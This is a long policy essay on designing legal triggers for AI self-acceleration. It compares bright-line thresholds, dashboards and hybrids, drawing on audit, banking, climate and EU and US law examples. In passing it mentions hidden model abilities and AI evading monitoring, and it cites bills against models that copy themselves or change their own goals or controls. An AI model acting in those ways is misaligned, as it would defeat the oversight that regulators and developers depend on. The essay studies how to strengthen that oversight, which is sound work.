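Volkswagen showed how easily a company can cheat on a test it knows in advance. Regulators measured diesel emissions with a standard laboratory test, and the company's software recognised the test and turned the pollution controls fully on. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 when they measured the cars on ordinary roads, where one model emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

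A regulator could do something similar with **unannounced indicators**. Suppose it has ten possible indicators, draws three at random each quarter after the laboratory has submitted its data, and acts if any of the three is over its threshold. If all ten would be over their thresholds but the laboratory has suppressed five, the chance of drawing only suppressed ones is 10/120, or 8%. Even with eight suppressed, it is only 47%. However, with the usual 10% false alarm rate for each indicator, the rule would raise a false alarm in 27% of quarters with no self-acceleration, so it is suitable for triggering an inspection but not a pause.

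Rotating tests make it harder for a laboratory to tune its models to particular questions. But a test that changes completely every quarter cannot measure a rate of progress, because its scores cannot be compared with earlier ones. Evaluators could replace only some of the questions each time and use the rest to link the old scale to the new one, much as Epoch AI links two benchmarks through the models tested on both. They would need to keep the reused questions secret.

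Audits are the main defence against fraud, and the best evidence on them comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that under this usual system, auditors reported 7% of factories as breaking the standard for particulates when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. In the other half of the experiment, auditors were assigned to factories at random and paid from a central fund, and a second team rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

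METR takes no payment from Anthropic, which removes one of the problems in Gujarat. But Anthropic still decides whether METR gets access and what it may see. A regulator that assigned evaluators and guaranteed their access would remove that dependence too. For a loss limit, Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to reveal abilities its developer has hidden. These auditors would need much the same skills as the laboratory's own researchers.

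Penalties have to be large because audits miss some false figures. If avoiding a pause is worth $1 billion to a company and an audit has a one-in-four chance of catching a false figure, the penalty must exceed $4 billion for the company to expect to lose money by cheating.

Penalties for withheld data are just as important, because a laboratory could otherwise suppress any signal with almost no consequence by not reporting it. One such penalty is to count a withheld reading as over its threshold. The penalty should apply only to data withheld from the evaluator, not to data withheld only from the public. METR had seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the November assessment, and could still use it in its conclusions. Requiring laboratories to publish such details could also help other developers speed up.

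All these defences work better against false or missing figures than against lawful adaptation. A laboratory that obeyed a loss limit and moved its researchers to reinforcement learning would pass every audit. To catch that, a trigger has to be based on something closer to the final result. Kaplan proposes tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last covers any route to faster progress, including unforeseen ones, but Anthropic and METR found it very hard to measure.

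## Which design gives clearer law?

A regulator needs legal authority to fine a laboratory for a false figure or order it to pause. Most thresholds for self-acceleration are in company policies, which the companies can rewrite. A legal trigger has to meet stricter demands, because laboratories need to know in advance what it requires and courts need to be able to review how officials apply it.

### Rules and standards

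Lawyers call a speed limit of 55 miles per hour a rule and "drive at a reasonable speed" a standard. In *Rules versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) traced the difference to timing. Lawmakers settle what a rule means before people act, while a judge or official settles much of what a standard means afterwards. Rules take more work to write, because someone has to do the research and decide the details, but less work to apply, because drivers and police only have to check a number.

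A bright line is a rule, and a dashboard that a committee weighs is a standard. A composite index is also a rule, because its formula sets in advance what result any set of readings will produce. Kaplow argued that complexity is separate from this distinction, since a rule can have many parts and a standard can be simple. A legislature can therefore use several indicators without losing certainty, because once it has defined them, a rule that triggers when three of five are met is as predictable as a single threshold.

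A rule is the cheaper choice if officials and companies will apply it often enough:

number of applications > (extra cost of writing the rule) / (saving each time someone applies it)

Suppose a numerical threshold costs $10 million to write and $0.1 million each time it is applied, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $1 million each time it is applied. The threshold costs $9 million more to write but saves $0.9 million per application, so it is cheaper overall after more than 10 applications.

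Kaplow concluded that rules suit conduct that is frequent and much the same each time, and that standards suit conduct that is rare or varied. This seems to favour a standard for self-acceleration, but the law would be applied often, because a regulator applies it every time it checks a laboratory, whether or not it finds anything. Quarterly checks of five laboratories would mean 20 applications a year, and the rule in this example would pay for itself in six months. The threshold would also have to stay useful for that long, which is harder to achieve. Anthropic changed its own definition twice in five months.

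The novelty of AI self-acceleration is a better argument for a standard than its rarity. More research improves a rule only if the information exists, and there are no past intelligence explosions to study. However, courts usually apply standards after the harm, as when a careless driver pays damages, and damages would be little use after a runaway acceleration. A regulator would have to apply the standard beforehand, by refusing a licence or issuing an order, so much would depend on its judgement.

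### Fair notice

US courts can strike down a law, or cancel a penalty, if people could not have known what the law prohibited. They are strictest about criminal laws. In 1982 the Supreme Court accepted less precision in business regulation, partly because companies can ask the regulator what a rule means. But in 2012 the Court set aside decisions against two broadcasters because the Federal Communications Commission had not warned them that brief swearing or nudity could count as indecent.

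A committee that fined a laboratory for "dangerous acceleration" based on a dashboard could lose in the same way. It would be safer to use the dashboard to determine when the regulator may issue an order, and to penalise a laboratory only if it disobeys that order. The order would give the laboratory notice of what it must do, which the dashboard can't.

OpenAI's threshold for halting development is vague even though it includes a number. It would be met if a generation's worth of improvement took a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasted for "several months". *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI defines neither a generation nor "several months". The essay proposes a halt when METR's time horizon passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation.

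A single trigger set at a two-month time horizon is much clearer on paper than a dashboard, but it may not be much easier to enforce. If the margin of error were as wide as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, a laboratory and its regulator could argue for more than a year about whether the laboratory's models had passed the threshold. METR has since added longer tasks, which should help.

### Judges and the burden of proof

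For forty years, US courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what such a law means. If Congress restricted "recursive self-improvement" without defining it, judges would eventually supply the definition.

Agencies have more freedom on technical questions. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Congress can also expressly leave a decision to an agency. A law that requires a regulator to set and update a threshold is therefore easier to defend in court than one that leaves the main term undefined. The regulator still has to justify its choices. A published formula makes this easier because a judge can follow the steps from the readings to the decision,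 whereas a committee has to write out its reasons each time.

The burden of proof can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose the law had set the line at twice the baseline, and the only evidence was METR's main benchmark estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taken at face value, this gives roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. A regulator who had to show that the laboratory had more likely than not crossed the line would lose. But the laboratory would also lose if it had to show by clear and convincing evidence that it was below the line, because a 60% chance of being below it is well short of that standard.

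The laboratory holds nearly all the evidence, which is a good reason to give it the burden of proof. But the measurements are so imprecise that a harmless laboratory might be unable to clear itself. That is tolerable if the consequence is an inspection, but hard to defend if it is a long pause.

### The bright line for failing banks

US banking law has had mandatory triggers for more than thirty years. During the 1980s, supervisors let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, which obliges supervisors to act as a bank's capital falls. These are some of its thresholds:

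| Category | Capital | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% of risk-weighted assets | The bank submits a plan to restore its capital, and its growth is limited |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% of risk-weighted assets | The regulator also imposes at least one stronger measure, such as a forced sale of shares |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | The regulator takes control of the bank, normally within 90 days |

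Tangible equity is roughly what shareholders would have left after the bank paid its debts, not counting hard-to-sell assets such as goodwill. Closing a bank at 2% instead of zero is meant to leave a margin for undiscovered losses.

The law leaves some room for judgement. Supervisors can treat a bank as one category lower if it operates unsafely, and can put off a closure if they document why another course is better. But they must act by default, so they have to justify waiting. The guide for the countercyclical buffer, by contrast, isn't binding.

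The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the system after the financial crisis. *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (GAO, 2011) found that every bank that entered the process because of low capital and then failed cost the deposit insurance fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were similar to those at failed banks that never entered the process.

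The main problem was that capital is a lagging indicator. A bank with $1 billion of assets and $50 million of equity has a capital ratio of 5%. If borrowers will never repay $70 million of its loans, its true equity is already minus $20 million. But its reported ratio stays at 5% until it writes the loans down, and a bank in trouble has good reason to delay that. The GAO advised regulators to consider additional triggers, such as measures of loan quality or of how heavily a bank lends to one sector.

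Regulators kept relying on capital. Silicon Valley Bank was classed as "well capitalised", the top category, when depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023, and regulators closed it the next morning.

The law dealt directly with the delays of the 1980s, and regulators told the GAO that it encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly, so the GAO's findings don't show that it was a mistake. The law made regulators act when the indicator fell, but it couldn't make the indicator fall sooner. A law that required a pause once AI progress had doubled would have the same limitation, because the progress rate is the slowest of the main signals.

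### The EU's number and its list

The EU's AI Act combines a number with a list. It places extra duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which it ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Their providers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Articles 51 and 52 set out how a model enters this class:

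1. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, meaning individual calculations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will.
2. The provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that this particular model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument.
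3. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.
4. The Commission can amend the number without a whole new law.

The Commission bases a designation on the criteria in Annex XIII, which cover the number of parameters, the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and autonomy, reach in the EU market, and the number of users. The criteria have no assigned weights, so Annex XIII is a dashboard. It includes one bright line of its own, a presumption of high market impact at 10,000 registered business users.

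This arrangement is easy to administer because most cases require only a count of operations, and the Commission needs to exercise judgement only in the exceptions. The provider, which knows the model best, has the burden of rebutting the presumption.

The number is a poor trigger for self-acceleration, though, because it measures the size of a training run, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. Annex XIII's autonomy criterion is closer, but none of the annex's criteria measures the pace of a company's progress or the share of research that its AI does. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the EU market, so it does less to regulate a model that a laboratory uses only to build the next one.

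### How a fixed number ages

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a training-compute threshold. According to National Law Review, it covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is ten times the European one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, notes that the Californian and European laws both use a compute threshold but differ in almost every other respect.

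In October 2025, Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* expected that more models could cross the compute threshold over time, which might bring more developers under the law. But Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warned that as algorithms become more efficient, the threshold could miss powerful models that need less compute while still catching older, inefficient ones.

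That warning was right about Anthropic. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that the company clarified that this figure includes the later stages of training, which California's definition also counts. A commenter replying to that post points out that "most" means the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold.

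SB 53 continues to cover Anthropic as a developer if even one of its models is above the threshold. But the law requires a transparency report with a release only when the released model is itself above the threshold. Anthropic apparently had no such duty for many of its 2026 models, though it publishes system cards anyway.

Self-acceleration would make a compute threshold become outdated faster. Reason Foundation assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 after about four and a half years. In the scenario that Davidson treated as dangerous, efficiency doubles every four months, and the same drop would take 13 months. A compute threshold is therefore least reliable in the situation that a self-acceleration law is meant to address.

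SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department can only recommend changes, so a new threshold would still need legislation. The European Commission can act more quickly.

### What the state laws require

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. All three focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier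 AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

SB 53 covers developers based on their size and requires them to report incidents on a list. The list includes harm from a model that escapes its developer's control, but not a doubling of the pace of research. A laboratory could therefore go from 26% to 90% AI-led research without having to report an incident.

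SB 53 could still give a self-acceleration threshold legal force indirectly. A large developer has to follow the safety framework it publishes, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company put a twofold threshold and a fixed response in that framework, it would break the law by crossing the threshold without carrying out the response. If it kept the threshold in a separate voluntary policy, the state would have much less to enforce. Because the company writes its own framework, the law gives it a reason to make few promises and word them loosely.

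GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this approach because acting early could lock in bad policy and waiting could leave society exposed. SB 53 instead lets companies design their own safety practices while producing evidence for later laws. This is close to Kaplow's advice to begin with a standard for a new kind of conduct and write the rule once there is something to base it on. The approach depends on getting that evidence before the danger arrives.

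California may legislate soon. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards in November, and state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on 7 December. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power that may go to AI research, require a delay before new models can help with that research, and possibly limit how fast capabilities grow. Officials would decide how the limits change over time. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but says that a year ago he would have worried that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively.

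### The federal proposals

Three of the main proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None of them had become law by early December. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law of his own in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The table compares what would set off the strongest measures in each proposal:

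| Proposal | What sets off the strongest measures | Number, list or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Officials find a model dangerous; no binding federal safety standards | Judgement |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | A developer wants to release an advanced model and needs approval | Judgement |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Officials decide to limit how fast capabilities grow | Judgement, which could produce a number |
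| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | A model improves itself, or changes its own goals or controls | A list of banned behaviours, with exceptions by judgement |
| Amodei's outline | Training looks too risky, or a much stronger model is ready to help build the next | Judgement, plus a fixed waiting period |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a trigger for self-acceleration because it deals directly with the speed of progress. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the pace of progress had doubled, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years at the old pace.

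The appeal of Amodei's waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, is that nobody has to measure an acceleration. If every new generation of models has to wait that long before working on its successor, there can be no more than about four to six generations a year, however good the models are. But the wait applies only to "much stronger" models, and without a definition of that phrase, a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Defining it would require a capability scale such as the AECI, which has problems with its units.

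Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, plans a bill that would draw the strictest line. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity, according to a summary given to CNBC (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*). Employees who disable safeguards and anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties. Because those penalties could include prison, courts would expect the bill to define self-improvement precisely.

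Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is similarly unclear. It would prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A jury could not tell from those words how many domains make a broad range. Both bills become clearer if an agency licenses particular models, because a developer knows whether it has a licence.

### Where does ordinary AI research end?

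There is no agreed definition for Khanna or anyone else to borrow. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit research group, set up a project on the problem in August 2026 with an $875,000 grant. IST acknowledges in *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. Jackson begins that work in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* by asking how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

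The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI system can improve its own design, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and the improved version then makes further improvements. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) adds that the system must propose, carry out, evaluate and adopt the changes without human involvement.

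According to Anthropic's figures, Claude writes more than 80% of the company's code. Each version also helps to build the next, so IST's definition arguably covers Anthropic already. But Anthropic was not close to meeting the definition with the extra condition in August 2026, when its figures showed that AI did none of the research entirely alone. A ban based on IST's wording could therefore outlaw the way frontier laboratories now work. If the ban included the extra condition, a laboratory might avoid it indefinitely by keeping one person to approve each change.

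A scale with several levels avoids having to choose. An essay on a Chinese business site, 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), proposes five:

| Level | What AI does | Legal response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with ordinary research | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolated systems and saved logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and changes a model's structure | Limits on resources and permissions; outside tests |
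| 4 | Does most of the research process | Special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Completes the whole loop | No unsupervised development; international evaluation of every experiment |

The essay would also require human approval for every major change and keep any one system from controlling the whole loop. Misclassifying a laboratory would then usually move it one step on the scale, rather than determine whether it is unrestricted or banned.

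The boundary between levels 3 and 4 still needs a definition of "most". Legislators could use Anthropic's automation index and set the line at 50% of research led by AI, compared with 26% in August. That would give laboratories clear notice, but the state would first need its own version of the index, because Anthropic designed the current one and its model, Claude, does the grading.

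## Which design moves the public and politicians to act?

Legislators may need public pressure or an agreement with rival countries before they pass even a clearly written law. Nobody has directly tested whether a bright line or a dashboard for AI self-acceleration is better at producing either. The evidence comes from laboratory games, warnings about other dangers and a few months of AI politics.

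### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such answers focal points, which people choose because each expects the others to choose them.

Focal points are especially useful to people who distrust each other. In the Second World War, neither side used poison gas on the battlefields of Europe. Schelling pointed out that "no gas" is a simple limit that enemies can recognise without negotiating. "Some gas" would have left open how much, where and against whom, and each side could have accused the other of cheating.

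A shared signal can help governments act together. Suppose ten governments are willing to restrict their AI laboratories, but only if at least seven act together. If each independently has a 60% chance of finding a dashboard alarming, the chance that at least seven do is only 38%. If they have all agreed to act when one published line is crossed, and there is a 60% chance of that happening, the chance of joint action is 60%. This advantage disappears when the evidence is strong. If both 60% chances rise to 80%, the chance of joint action is 88% with separate readings and 80% with the shared line.

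### Games with a known or unknown threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how people cooperate to avoid a shared disaster. They put 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05. If the group contributed too few, each player lost €15. Before contributing, players announced a group target and a personal pledge, neither binding.

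When a group of ten needed exactly 150 chips, the obvious share was 15 each. If the other nine gave their share, the last player could save €15 by spending €6, so cooperating paid. Groups that knew the threshold avoided disaster in 18 of 20 games, including all ten in which the size of the loss was uncertain.

In the other 20 games, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Disaster was certain in 16 of them and at least 80% likely in the rest. Within that range, one more chip cut the risk by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the player who bought it. With the €0.05 payment, the player got back €0.20 for a chip that cost €1. The chip was worth €2 to the whole group, but each player did better by letting someone else buy it.

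Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the width of the range:

| Chips needed | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip within the range | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | No range | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
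| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed at the point the theory predicted, when a chip became worth less to its buyer than it cost. Trust collapsed too, as 98% of players gave at least what they had pledged when the threshold was known, compared with 18% when the range of possible thresholds was widest.

An uncertain threshold still raised contributions. In *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), groups contributed an average of 49 chips with no threshold, 77 with an uncertain one and 151 with a known one.

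Better information can help even if it arrives late, but it has to be precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six play ten rounds with a threshold between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups were warned that the range was narrower. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 made no significant difference, but narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised later contributions to about the level of groups that had known the threshold all along. At a threshold of $120, 70% of the groups given the narrower of these two ranges would have avoided disaster, compared with 30% of groups that got no warning, although with ten groups of each kind that difference could be chance.

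### An agreed line over an uncertain danger

Nobody knows how fast AI progress can get before it becomes dangerous, so a twofold threshold is a line that people chose, whereas the players who succeeded faced one that the game imposed. The closest test of a chosen line is *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016). Groups of five set their own target, but the risk of disaster fell gradually as their contributions rose from 50 to 100 chips. On average, they pledged less than the target and then gave less than they had pledged. Letting players grade each other's conduct raised targets and pledges more than contributions. Grading at the end worked best, cutting the average risk of disaster from 84% to 62%, but the increase in contributions behind that drop was only borderline statistically significant.

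So agreeing on a number doesn't by itself give people a reason to respect it. A penalty can. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. In their model, cooperation can hold if

loss from crossing the threshold ≥ (cost of a chip − its direct return) × width of the uncertain range

With a range of 100 chips, the loss would have to be at least €95 instead of €15. The same reasoning applies to a legal line that officials can measure only roughly. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for Anthropic's acceleration is wide, so a laboratory that slowed slightly would barely change its chance of a penalty. A regulator would need a more precise measurement or a much larger penalty.

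These games are evidence for known thresholds over unknown ones, but they didn't test a bright line against a dashboard. The players were also students playing for a few euros, and their behavior is a weak guide to how governments or companies would behave.

### The 2°C target

The 2°C climate target is a simple line drawn across a gradual risk. Randalls (2010), in *History of the 2°C climate target*, traces it partly to a "traffic light" system for managing climate risks. In the 1990s, German government advisers proposed a safe zone defined by both the amount and speed of warming. Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann (2016), in *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris*, recall that discussions with scientists and others gradually reduced this zone to a straight line at 2°C, because people outside science could not use the rate of change. They doubt that 195 countries could have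 negotiated a limit on ocean heat in exajoules.

The 2°C climate target succeeded as a focal point. Governments adopted it at Copenhagen in 2009 and Cancún in 2010, and in Paris in 2015 they agreed to keep warming "well below" it. Because the target was a specific number, vulnerable countries could bargain for a lower one, and they won a commitment to pursue 1.5°C.

The 2°C target did much less to cut emissions. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, call it useful for anchoring discussions but ineffective in triggering the cuts required. They also object that no scientific assessment ever justified 2°C as a safe level, though much of the public believes one did. *2°C* (2011), a history of the target, describes it as the most readable wording available but also the vaguest and least binding. Countries could all accept it because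 it didn't specify what each had to do.

In 2014 David Victor and Charles Kennel proposed replacing the 2°C warming target with a dashboard. They compared this to the way doctors track blood pressure, heart rate and weight rather than one number, according to UC San Diego's *‘Ditch the 2° C Warming Goal’*. Rahmstorf and Joe Romm of the Center for American Progress quickly challenged the proposal, according to *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014). Knutti and colleagues point out that several targets can be combined, but that doing so starts a dispute over which to include and how to weight them. Governments kept the temperature target, so nobody knows whether a dashboard would have cut emissions faster.

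### The colour-coded terror alert

A simple signal can also fail. In March 2002 the US government introduced a terrorism alert with five colours, from green for low risk to red for severe. Officials chose the colour by judging intelligence that the public could not see. For nine years the national level never dropped below yellow, the middle colour. The alert reached red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners.

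People could learn little from a scale that hardly moved, and the colours came with only general advice to be vigilant. The hidden criteria also invited suspicion. Tom Ridge, who had run the system, wrote in 2009 that colleagues pressed him to raise the level just before the 2004 election, and that he wondered whether the reason was security or politics. In 2011 the government replaced the colours with alerts that describe a particular threat, advise people what to do and expire on a stated date.

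The alert looked like a single bright-line trigger but worked like a composite dashboard whose indicators the public couldn't see. An AI warning level would have the same weakness if a committee set it from confidential data without publishing its criteria.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

People could respond less to a bright line that is triggered too often, but the evidence for this "cry wolf" effect is mixed. Most of it concerns tornadoes, and about three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms.

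From 1986 to 2004, tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the US where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12–29% more deaths. Trainor et al. (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But in the southeastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found in *Cry Wolf Effect* that a county's actual false-alarm record didn't predict whether residents took shelter. Residents there thought warnings were more accurate than they were.

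The casualty figures deserve more weight because they record what happened rather than what people reported doing, although areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways. The findings apply only loosely to AI because sheltering from a tornado takes minutes, while pausing AI development could cost a company billions. Politicians may therefore lose patience after a single false alarm.

How officials present a warning also affects whether people act on it. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues that people stop complying fastest when they treat alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. It suggests presenting an alert as a sign of raised risk instead. This favours a dashboard or graded scale, provided people can see why the level changed, which they could not with the terror alert.

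### What AI campaigners asked for

Campaigners on AI have mostly asked for limits without numbers. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called on governments to agree on international "red lines" by the end of 2026. One of their examples was a ban on AI that can copy itself without human control. Such a ban prohibits a kind of behaviour, so it needs no composite index.

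In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the means to enforce a limit before anyone had agreed on one. In September, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, demanded that governments press companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once, until research has made it safe. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) gives no figure for the limit, so the demand is less clear than a total ban would be, because it leaves open how much self-improvement is too much.

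Brakel was responding to a joint call by heads of state for control of frontier AI, which he welcomed as the first time they had recognized that companies could not manage the risks alone. The call came less than two weeks after Anthropic published its 26% figure, but there is little reason to think the figure prompted it. The heads of several AI companies had already called for a slowdown, and Brakel cited a series of increasingly severe incidents to justify binding oversight. The main federal proposals that followed don't use 26% or a twofold speedup as a trigger either.

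### Which numbers travelled?

Both of Anthropic's best-known figures reached a wide audience, but the caveats fared differently:

| Figure | How a news outlet put it | Missing from that summary |
|---|---|---|
| 26% of research led by AI | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision | Claude graded the tasks, and the figure doesn't measure speed |
| Progress about twice as fast | Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago" | The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

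The first summary comes from an Associated Press explainer in Fortune, *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), which also said that the models were not yet working fully autonomously. The second is the opening summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). It also described METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, as "a year ago".

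Critics conveyed more of the uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, mentions the redacted evidence and the dependence on tasks with checkable answers. But he also describes METR's report as commissioned by Anthropic, which could lead readers to assume, wrongly, that Anthropic paid METR for it.

The 26% figure had no threshold attached, and the Scripps summary doesn't mention Anthropic's threshold. Both numbers seem to have spread because they are short and easy to repeat. Dashboards and bright lines can supply such numbers equally well, so this coverage is weak evidence for either design.

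### What a dashboard shows, and who has to act on it

A dashboard can show a trend before any line is crossed. The share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. A bright line at 50% would not have been crossed in that time, although the trend was already a good reason to prepare.

A dashboard also avoids implying that everything just below a line is safe. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, groups that needed 150 chips gave 151 on average. That small margin was sensible because they knew exactly where the danger began. A laboratory that stayed just below a trigger by holding its progress at 1.9 times the baseline could claim to be equally careful, even if the real danger began at 1.5.

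A dashboard's weakness is that nobody in particular has to respond. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Later studies found a weaker effect in clearly dangerous emergencies, and officials have formal duties that bystanders don't. Still, a regulator, a company board and a legislature looking at the same worrying indicators could each wait for one of the others to act. The rules for a bright line can name the person who must act, but so can the rules for a dashboard.

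People can also choose the indicator that suits them. Salvaggio quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who predicted in November 2026 that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months. Against this, Salvaggio cites a study in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished research papers and the human authors graded the results. The agents could build the software for experiments but did badly at choosing hypotheses and recognising when to start over. A politician who wants to act can cite METR's doubling, while one who wants to wait can cite the agents' poor results in that study. Unless they agreed on a rule beforehand, neither has to accept the other's evidence.

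## Can the designs be combined, and what would each have reported in autumn 2026?

Politicians can agree beforehand on a hybrid trigger that uses both designs. A bright line determines the decisions that would do little harm if wrong, and people reading a dashboard make those that would do more harm.

### Four ways to combine them

The simplest hybrid has four steps, shown here with illustrative numbers:

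1. Every quarter, the laboratory sends an outside evaluator its readings for all the indicators.
2. If the progress rate is at least 1.5 times the baseline, the laboratory has thirty days to write a full report and give evaluators access to its staff and data. Nobody uses any judgement at this step.
3. A panel reads the report and the whole dashboard. It has sixty more days to decide, in writing, whether to order something costly, such as a pause.
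4. If the panel misses its deadline, a default applies. For example, the laboratory may not increase the computing power it uses for AI research until the panel decides.

The line has to be low because the panel meets only when the line is crossed. Suppose the line catches 95% of dangerous accelerations but also fires in 40% of quiet quarters, each time requiring a needless report. If the panel then orders a pause in 80% of the real cases and 10% of the false alarms, it would pause work before 76% of dangerous accelerations and in 4% of quiet quarters. With a stricter line that catches only 60% of dangerous accelerations, the same panel would order a pause before just 48% of them.

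Amodei's outline for a law would make some of the easier steps permanent. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its five principles, including embedded evaluators with employee-like access and a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement. If evaluators are always inside the company, crossing the line only has to trigger the report and the panel's meeting. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR came at Anthropic's invitation in 2026. A legal duty to give access would have made it harder to drop the planned check of how the company divides its computing power.

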